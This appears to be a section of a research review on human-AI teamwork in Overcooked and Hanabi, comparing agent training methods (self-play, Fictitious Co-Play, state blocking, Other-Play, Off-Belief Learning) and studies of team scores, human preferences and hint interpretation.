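Language models can also write policy trees. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system for Overcooked in which a model writes the rules as text, revises them using earlier trees and their scores, and converts them into a program. As in the Minecraft agent, one tree infers what the partner is doing and the other uses that inference to choose an action.

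## Overcooked: how much the partner's own behavior decides

The Minecraft experiments varied the explanation while keeping the agent's rules the same. In most experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, only the partner changes, and people learn nothing about it in advance. These experiments therefore show how much a mixed team's score can change without any explanation.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

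The research version of Overcooked is a simplified copy of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the goal is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of them.

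If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves, so two cooks who meet in a narrow passage and keep trying to walk forward can stay stuck for the rest of the game. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a display that shows the person the partner's predicted moves as arrows, which could help the person step aside in time. Cooks can also fail when both fetch a dish and nobody fills the pot.

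*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version and five kitchens that researchers still use.

| Kitchen | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to avoid bumping into each other in a tiny space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who should do which job, since each cook is closer to different things |
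| Coordination Ring | Which way to go around a narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | How to supply each other, since neither can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | That passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it |

### Agents that had only played with themselves

Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at competitive games. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success should not carry over to cooperation, where an agent that counts on its partner's best move can get the worst result when the partner does something else.

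To test this, they trained one kind of agent in self-play, another in a small population of agents that practiced with each other, and a third with a model of human play as its partner. To build this model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network on half of the recordings to predict what a person would do next. They used the other half to build a separate human proxy, which served as the test partner.

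The first two kinds of agent scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match a network that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better, though its training partner and the proxy both came from the same small set of recordings.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model again scored higher than the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population agent (*p* < 0.01), but by less than it had with the proxy. It did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it outscored pairs of people. It did worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the human model imitated people poorly.

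These results exclude 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in many the people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

The self-play agents behaved rigidly. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots, so an agent might wait for a person to empty that pot while the person was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go the same way around, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way.

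People learned to work around these habits. In Cramped Room, for example, they noticed that the agent always took the same route to the serving counter and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the choice of agent mattered less with people than with the proxy, which couldn't learn. A proxy like this is also unsuitable for testing an explanation, because it can't use one.

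### Training with a population of partners

Recording human games is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced them with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they develop different habits.
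2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, about half as good as it will become, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96. Because the partners can't adapt to it, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Training with the weaker partners was essential. With a human proxy, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent only with the fully trained partners, the average fell to 4.7. With an untrained partner, the same change lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Increasing the number of original agents from 4 to 32 raised the average with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

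Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners, earning ten cents for every soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a model of human play (*p* < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, although its lead over the agent trained with the human model was narrow (*p* = 0.047).

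The best agent moved around more than the others in most kitchens and used both pots about equally, as people did. One participant wrote that some partners went around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". People preferred the agent trained with the human model to the one from the ordinary population, even though the two produced similar numbers of soups.

A half-trained agent may play quite differently from a human beginner. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, compared saved versions of self-play agents with people in Overcooked and found that the agents did not represent the range of human skill. Such agents also don't cover everything a person might want to do. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato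 soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. A person who knew that the agent only made onion soup could switch to onions, so even a short explanation might help.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Practice with varied partners could help an agent learn to handle different conventions, such as going clockwise or counterclockwise. It could also expose the agent to more situations, so that it can cope with an onion in an unusual place. Carroll and colleagues had considered the second explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely to be the main reason.

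*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show that an agent can fail for the second reason alone. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has an odd-numbered and an even-numbered light bulb, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He can always win by checking whether its number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a convention. But agents trained in self-play often failed with new partners, because Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his training partner used.

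To find out how much of this happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play and tested them with one another. They then trained ten more that started each practice game from a mid-game situation recorded when two different agents had played together. These agents still practiced only with copies of themselves, so they couldn't learn one another's conventions.

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Self-play score with added situations | Cross-play score with added situations |
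|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to about 8. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores doubled, but the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71. Players can circle the ring in either direction, a real choice between conventions that may explain some of the remaining gap.

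They tested these agents only with each other, but they saw similar failures when they themselves tried the older agents from Carroll and colleagues. If a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up the same onion and putting it down. Telling this person to keep the counters clear might help a lot, while explaining the agent's conventions would do little.

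Gessler and colleagues also designed new kitchens in which coordination is harder to avoid. The cooks can see only nearby squares, and in some kitchens only one of them can see which soup to make. That cook might signal the recipe by putting an ingredient on a certain counter, or press a button that shows the recipe to both cooks but deducts points. Wrong deliveries also lose points.

In one of these kitchens, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with strangers. Adding unfamiliar situations to their training raised their score with strangers only to −17. None of the methods that Gessler and colleagues tried closed the gap in any of the six new kitchens. However, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs written by GPT-6 Astra have since averaged 137 to 211 points in cross-play in those kitchens.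 If a partner signals by placing ingredients, a dictionary of its signals could give a person information they need and can't get by looking around. The new kitchens are therefore better than the original ones for testing a translation.

### Newer partners, tested with people

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by making parts of the game costly for the practice partners. A *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, including where the cooks are and what they are holding. In the simplest version, the partner's reward at each step is

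*r*′ = *r* − α if the game enters a blocked state, and *r*′ = *r* otherwise

where *r* is the normal reward and α is the penalty. If the usual route past the pots becomes costly, the partner has to find another way to make soup. In practice, Kang and colleagues also penalize states close to the blocked one, and they gradually stop blocking states that are essential, such as picking up a plate.

The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself. It always receives the normal reward and never learns which states are blocked. Its average cross-play score in Counter Circuit was 168, compared with 38 when it trained without the partners that had to avoid blocked states.

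Forty people then played one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens, without knowing which kind they had. The table compares six of the seven kinds. The cross-play figures are averages over the five kitchens.

| How the agent trained | Cross-play score | Soups delivered per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| With a population rewarded for varied behavior | 108 | 2.1 |
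| With partners that sometimes move at random | 126 | 2.6 |
| With partners generated by a model of past play | 153 | 1.4 |
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |

Changing only the partner more than doubled the number of soups delivered. State blocking came first both in cross-play and with people, but cross-play predicted the rest of the order badly. Fictitious Co-Play came second in cross-play, but with human partners it delivered little more than self-play. The agent trained with partly random partners scored low in cross-play but came second with people. Perhaps random moves prepare an agent for people better than the habits of other trained agents do.

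The name of a training method is a poor guide to how well an agent will play with an unfamiliar partner. In the Forced Coordination layout, the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged 199 points with their own copies, and those of Kang and colleagues averaged 200. In cross-play, where agents are paired with partners they didn't train with, Gessler's agents averaged 138 and Kang's only 10. Replacing one "self-play agent" with another halfway through an experiment could therefore change the result completely.

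Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen as well as the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of partners in self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. The main agent then practiced with these partners in many kitchens. It also learned to predict the state of the game one step later, which requires anticipating the partner's actions to some extent.

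The 73 participants each played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than each of the other five. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically for the one they were tested in. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

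One of the agents it beat came from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), in which 25 people played Coordination Ring with four kinds of AI partner. Of the four, only that agent did better than an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). The best AI partners may therefore already be about as good as a skilled person in this small kitchen, which would leave less for an explanation to improve.

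Zhang and colleagues also found that their agent acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent held an onion, the nearer pot needed two more onions, and the farther pot needed one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot, relying on the partner to finish it. With a beginner, it more often completed the farther pot to make sure of at least one soup. A simple classifier could estimate the partner's level of training from the agent's internal activity, and its estimates for people loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

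An adaptive agent complicates a test of an explanation. If the explanation makes a person play better, the agent may start treating them as a more skilled partner. Its behavior would then change even though its policy is the same with and without the explanation, and some of the team's gain would come from the agent's response to the person. The whole gain is still an effect of the explanation, but it doesn't directly measure how much the person learned.

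### The same policy at two speeds

An agent can also be a bad partner because it is too fast. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' experiment mentioned moving more slowly than the agents. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested the effect of speed by running the same self-play policy at two paces. With 91 people, the agent acted on every frame of the game. With another 85, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human players. Each person played 20 games.

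Roessling and colleagues compared these teams with pairs of people and pairs of agents. They summarize each comparison as a ratio:

ratio = mixed team's average score / average score of the better uniform team

A uniform team consists of two people or two agents. A ratio above 1 would mean that the mixed team outperformed both kinds of uniform team. The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed.

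The ratio rose nearly sixfold, but it would have risen even if the mixed teams had delivered the same number of soups, because slowing the agent also slows the pairs of agents. At full speed, these pairs were the better uniform team, so their score was the denominator. At human speed, they did about as well as pairs of people (*p* = 0.99).

Suppose pairs of people and pairs of slowed agents each deliver 10 soups. A ratio of 0.75 then means that mixed teams with a slowed agent deliver 7.5. The number of soups that the ratio of 0.13 represents depends on how many soups the pairs of fast agents deliver.

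| Soups by two fast agents (assumed) | Soups by a person and a fast agent | Soups by a person and a slowed agent | Change in the mixed team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 7.5 | Nearly triples |
| 40 | 5.2 | 7.5 | Rises by 44% |
| 58 | 7.5 | 7.5 | None |

All three rows match the reported ratios, and Roessling and colleagues do not give the average scores needed to tell which is closest to the truth. They do report that mixed teams with the fast agent did worse than pairs of people, which in this example means fewer than 10 soups. Within that limit, the real change could be anything from a fall of about a quarter to a nearly sixfold rise.

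The fast pairs of agents seem to have been very far ahead, since the type of team accounted for 94% of the variation in scores at full speed, compared with 4% at human speed. Much of the change in the ratio therefore probably comes from the denominator. Roessling and colleagues write that matching the pace "did not improve aggregate team performance". At human speed, the mixed teams still did worse than pairs of people (*p* = 0.04) and pairs of agents (*p* = 0.03).

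The slower pace did change how the teams worked. People did more than their share of every job with the fast agent, but when it was slowed, the agent put more of the onions in the pot and people did more of the plating and delivering. Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so a slow human partner put it in unfamiliar situations. This may be the same problem that Gessler and colleagues found, caused here by the agent's speed.

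The comparison between speeds is also weaker than in a single randomized experiment, because the researchers recruited the two groups for separate studies. They excluded 10 of the 101 people who played with the fast agent and 24 of the 109 who played with the slowed one, partly for not doing the necessary kitchen tasks. An agent that leaves people little to do, or gets in their way, can affect who does those tasks.

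### Keeping the partner and the pace the same

Changing the partner has had a much larger effect in Overcooked than adding explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha found that teams that received status messages scored about 9% lower than teams without them, a difference that was not significant. Kang and colleagues found that people delivered 2.4 times as many soups with the best agent as with the self-play agent. If the group with the explanation also had a slightly better partner, the partner could easily produce the whole gain.

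A fair comparison therefore needs the same trained agent in both conditions, not just the same training method. Researchers who use several copies from different training runs, as Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, can give both groups the same mix of copies. If an agent keeps learning during the experiment, it needs to start each person's first game in the same state.

Pace is easier to change by accident. A researcher might slow the agent down to give people time to read its messages. The comparison group, which gets no messages, would then need the slower agent too, since the extra time might also help them. Even at a fixed speed, someone who stops to read falls further behind the agent and may leave it in situations its training didn't cover. A true and useful message could therefore lower the score, so it is worth recording how long people stand still and how often the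 agent gets stuck.

As in the lever game, an explanation can help most when the partner is bad at playing with strangers. A person who knows that a rigid agent always goes clockwise can avoid many collisions in Coordination Ring, but the same information helps little with an agent that follows whichever direction the person chooses.

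## Hanabi with partners who have never met

Hanabi players have less information about their partners than Overcooked players, who can watch where a partner walks and what it picks up. Each Hanabi player sees everyone's cards except their own and learns about their own hand mostly from a few short hints. Two players who interpret the same hint differently can lose the game within a few turns.

### At most 29 hints

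The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack in each color, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards. On their turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
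- Discard a card and draw a new one. This wins back a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays on the table. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

A team that loses all three lives scores zero under the published rules, although some researchers let it keep its points. Otherwise the game ends when all five stacks are complete, or one round after someone draws the last card.

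Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. A player must know both a card's color and its number to be certain what it is, and the team has 25 cards to play. One hint can cover several cards, but 29 hints are too few to identify them all. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning.

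Experienced players do this with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take turns in that order. The team can play a white 2 now, but it must play a red 1 before a red 2. Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. Cara will probably take it for the white 2 and play it. Ben can see that it is the red 2, and the only sensible reason for Ann to mislead Cara is that Ben holds the red 1, most likely as the card he drew last. He plays that card without knowing what it is, and Cara can then successfully play her red 2. Ann has used one token to get two cards played. If Ben had not followed her reasoning, the team would have lost a life.

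### How self-play produces a private code

People can work out a finesse by asking what a partner must have been thinking. The codes that agents develop in self-play often can't be worked out this way. Hu and colleagues tested 12 agents trained with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

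The lever game, in which nine levers are worth 1 point each and a tenth is worth 0.9, shows how such codes arise. Early in training, an agent pulls levers almost at random. If it happens to pull the third lever slightly more often, its copy scores slightly more by doing the same, which makes the third lever an even better choice. Soon both pull it every time. Another pair may settle on the seventh lever in the same way. Agents trained through self-play avoid the 0.9 lever because a pair that trains together can always score more with another one.

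The colors in Hanabi are like the nine equal levers. If all the red cards became blue and all the blue cards red, the game would be the same, so nothing but chance decides which color comes to mean "discard". Other-Play prevents this by changing what training rewards. If *J* is the expected score of two players with policies π₁ and π₂, the two methods maximize different quantities:

self-play: *J*(π₁, π₂)

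Other-Play: the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabeling φ

A relabeling swaps things that the rules treat alike. In the lever game it shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that pulls one of them can expect only 1/9 of a point, and the lever worth 0.9 is the better choice. In Hanabi it shuffles the colors, which can be ordered in 120 ways. During training, each player sees the colors under its own random labels. If an agent uses red hints as a signal to discard, its partner may see them as blue or green, and the signal fails.

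Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it. But Other-Play can't remove a code that treats all colors alike. One agent still used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

The 20 board game players who tried two of these agents averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages count the points teams had scored before losing all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. People did badly with the self-play agent even though it had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

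### Off-Belief Learning, level by level

Other-Play works only if the designer can list the game's interchangeable parts. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead controls how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. The agent interprets past moves as if a much simpler player had made them, but assumes when planning that future moves will be sensible.

A small game shows why the past and the future need different treatment. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light, which loses no points but has no meaning of its own. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point.

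Self-play agents used the light as a code. With partners from other training runs, they won 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the other half. An older approach trains Alice to do well with a partner who moves at random. She then ends the game for 1 point, because showing the animal to someone who guesses at random would waste points. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats Alice's past move as random, so he learns nothing from the light, but he still believes what he sees. Alice expects him to use what he sees, so she removes the barrier to show him the animal, and the team earns 5 points whichever training runs the agents come from.

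In Hanabi, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a level-0 player that moves at random. Train a network to guess a player's hidden hand from the record of such games.
2. Train a level-1 player. At each turn, the training program draws a possible hand from the network's guesses, tries a move, and has a partner with the same level-1 policy respond. The outcome shows the player how good the move was.
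3. Train a new guessing network on games between level-1 players, use it to train level 2 in the same way, and continue upward.

By Bayes' rule, the player's belief about its own hand is

belief in a hand ∝ p(hand) × p(partner's moves | hand, policy of the level below)

At level 1, the second factor is the same for every hand that fits the facts, because a random player ignores the cards. A level-1 player therefore learns nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. Suppose your partner tells you at the start of a game that one of your cards is green, and you can see no other green cards. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so a level-1 player gives the card a 30% chance of being a playable 1.

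A level-2 player considers what a level-1 partner would have done. That partner gives no secret signals but prefers to share useful facts. If it would give this hint four times as often for a 1 as for any other card, the chance that the card is a 1 rises to (3 × 4) / (3 × 4 + 7), or 63%. A level-2 player may therefore play the card sooner, which gives its partner more reason to save the hint for playable cards. A level-3 player takes this into account. Conventions also develop this way, but each follows from the level below instead of arising at random.

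Hu and colleagues prove that, once they fix the starting player and one training setting, each level has a single solution. Separate training runs should therefore produce nearly the same agent. The proof requires players to take turns, and in the lever game, where both act at once, the method is no better than self-play.

They also tested the agents with Clone Bot, a network that imitates games people played on an online board game site.

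| Agent | With a copy | With a separately trained agent | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 reached nearly 21 points without any conventions. It had full information about the color and number of more than 60% of the cards it played. A score of 20 in Hanabi therefore doesn't prove that two players understand each other's signals, because skilled players can reach that score using literal facts alone.

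Reading more into a partner's moves helps only if the partner intended that meaning. With an Other-Play agent that mainly used number hints to signal "play this card", the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4. With an agent that relied more on color hints, the score rose from 18.74 to 21.78.

### Compatible with each other but not with people

Clone Bot was one of several stand-ins for human players. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues introduced a larger test, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). It provides human proxies trained on more than 147,000 human games, so that researchers can compare agents cheaply and repeat one another's tests. Chirra and colleagues tested several existing kinds of agent with two of these proxies. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows the basic H-Group conventions, a written system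 that many players agree on before a game.

| How the agent trained | With a copy | With a separately trained agent | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with an entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

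The entropy bonus rewards an agent for varying its choices, which discourages it from treating one color differently from another for no reason. The bonus added almost nine points to the cross-play score (the score between separately trained agents), but nothing to the score with the AH2AC2 bots. The agents with the best cross-play score did worst with these bots. They had all learned the same way of playing, which differs from how people play.

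Off-Belief Learning did much better with the AH2AC2 bots at level 4 than at level 6. The extra levels may not be the cause of the difference, since the two agents also used different learning algorithms.

Every agent averaged less than 6 points with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues gave zero to any team that lost all its lives, so an average of 5 need not mean that games typically stalled at 5 points. If successful games averaged 20, about three quarters of all games would have ended at zero. A few misread hints are enough to reduce a game's score to zero. The difference between 5 and 21 also gives a rough idea of how much explaining this partner's conventions could add. Chirra and colleagues got much closer to 21 with AI players that had the conventions in writing.

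The results with Will-Hanabi also show that "human-like" can mean different things. The AH2AC2 bots learned from the habits of many players, while Will-Hanabi follows one set of rules. Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning averaged 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots and 5.19 with Will-Hanabi. A person who has never heard of the H-Group might also find Will-Hanabi's hints confusing.

Learned agents have also played poorly with agents that follow simple rules. Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, trained 11 agents with the same settings. Most of these scored above 10 with one another, but none reached 8 with any of six rule-based agents, which all cooperated well among themselves. Jeon and Kim also counted how often two agents would choose different moves in the same situation, and found that pairs that differed more scored lower (correlation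 −0.978). Much of that correlation may reflect the divide between learned and rule-based agents.

Training with a rule-based partner does not necessarily prepare an agent to play with unfamiliar partners. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that most of their learned agents played well only with the partners they had trained with, although one training partner led to a much more flexible policy.

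A very small amount of human data can help. In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents they didn't know. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winning agent, which Kantack built. The agent rates each possible move on 12 factors, such as whether it plays a card that a hint has singled out. Kantack first adjusted the factors' weights to match 376 of his own decisions. He then trained a second version to score well when paired with this imitation of him. The second version averaged 16.5 points with people, about 4 more than an agent trained by Off-Belief Learning.

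Kantack reports that pairs of people on one online site average 17 points. The AH2AC2 bots average 23.80 with copies of themselves, so they probably resemble strong, practiced players more than ordinary ones. Bots also don't lose patience with a partner, and Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) point out that agents trained on human games probably miss how people change their play when they stop trusting one.

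### Partners people like

In an earlier study by the same research group, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played one series of games with a learned agent, Other-Play, and another with a rule-based agent, SmartBot, without knowing which was which. Scores were about the same, but people preferred SmartBot. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found the Other-Play agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

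The 2025 study tested whether people would dislike other learned agents too. Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another. The eight agents in the study included SmartBot, Other-Play, three levels of Off-Belief Learning and an agent that moved at random. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a partner that scored well. After each set of four games, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable". Siu and colleagues summed six of these answers into a teamwork rating.

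The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents, so people don't dislike partners just because they are learned. Other-Play and SmartBot received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues say this largely agrees with their earlier result, but it is weaker than the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021.

Team score was only loosely related to the rating. With the random agent excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Siu and colleagues stress that an agent's score with separately trained agents of its own kind predicted ratings slightly better (a correlation of 0.23). This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only five learned agents and gives each a single score. With so few agents, many of their characteristics could correlate with the ratings by chance.

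Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card wouldn't fit. Siu and colleagues suggest that such moves help explain the low ratings for Other-Play. In games between agents, however, such moves made up about 1.2% of Other-Play's moves and 1.0% of those by two of the Off-Belief agents, which people liked. People also scored higher with the Off-Belief agents, which may account for part of the difference in ratings.

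Siu and colleagues propose either training agents to avoid moves that look irrational or explaining the moves to people beforehand. Such an explanation might improve the ratings without changing the score.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires for judging a partner. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about what the partner seemed able to do, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about whether the two felt like a team and what each contributed. In one test, 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

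On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the person's cooperativity at 4.1 on average, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the learned agent's at 2.4. The small difference between the person and the rule-based agent (*p* = 0.02) may have arisen partly because, before participants filled in the questionnaire, the researchers told them whether they had played with a person or an AI.

That can't explain the much larger difference between the two agents. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and Attig and colleagues chose the learned agent because they expected people to find it harder to understand. Its low rating is good evidence that the scale distinguishes bad partners from good ones, but we can't conclude much from it about learned partners in general, especially given the high ratings for Off-Belief Learning.

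### Liking, predicting and scoring

A questionnaire records how people felt about the partnership. In the Hanabi test, perceived cooperativity varied mostly with how competent the partner seemed, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.84. Someone can report understanding a partner's intentions and be wrong, or dislike a partner because they understand it well and know that it plays badly.

Measuring how well people predict a partner requires a comprehension probe, such as a question about what the partner will do next or what it meant by a hint. None of these three studies of preferences reports using one. The statement "The bot is predictable" only measures whether people thought they could predict it. Even accurate prediction doesn't guarantee points, since an agent that discards on every turn is perfectly predictable but never scores.

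The team score depends on both players' skill, the cards they draw and how well each understands the other. A person may read every hint correctly and still lose because the agent misreads the person's hints. Two cautious players may score well while missing most of what the other intends, since using only the literal facts in hints can earn nearly 21 points. In the 2021 study, people scored about the same with two partners but felt very differently about them. Neither the scores nor the feelings show which partner people could predict better.

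## What people read into a Hanabi hint

A single play in Hanabi is easier to interpret than the score of a whole game. When a player puts down a card they can't see, a researcher can calculate how likely it was to fail if the hints had only their literal meaning. If the player's cards fail much less often than that, the partner's choice of hints was probably a clue as well. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) turned this idea into a measure and applied it to about 87,000 plays by people and programs.

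### From a hint to a probability

Suppose hints have narrowed one of a player's cards to red or blue, and to any number except 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card can be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 across the partner's hand and the discard pile. The table shows which copies are left.

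| Possible card | Copies the player can't see | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies would fit, so the card's *literal failure probability* is 5/8, or 62.5%. This assumes the player knows nothing about the rest of their hand. If hints had already shown that another of their cards was the last red 2, this card couldn't be a red 2. Fukushima and colleagues therefore calculate the exact probability by counting every complete hand consistent with the hints.

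The *convention gap* compares these predictions with what happened:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

If a player made 100 plays like the one in the example and 10 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

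- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content. For example, the partner might pick one of the player's cards at random and name its color or number.
- The player acts only on what they have seen and heard in the game, without peeking or chatting.

A fair shuffle makes every deck order equally likely at the start. A partner who picks cards at random would have been just as likely to make the same moves with any order that fits the game so far, so the moves give no reason to favor one of these orders over another. The player has no other information, so the literal probability is the true probability, and cards fail at the predicted rate. A clever player can choose safer cards, but this lowers the predicted and actual failure rates equally.

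A partner who prefers to point at playable cards breaks the second condition, because a card they point at is more likely to fit than the hint's literal content implies. Even a partner who chooses at random among all legal hints breaks it slightly, because the rules forbid hints that match no card, which makes the number of legal hints depend on the player's hand. In simulations, such partners produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. With partners that met all the conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over two million plays.

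### People and programs

| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
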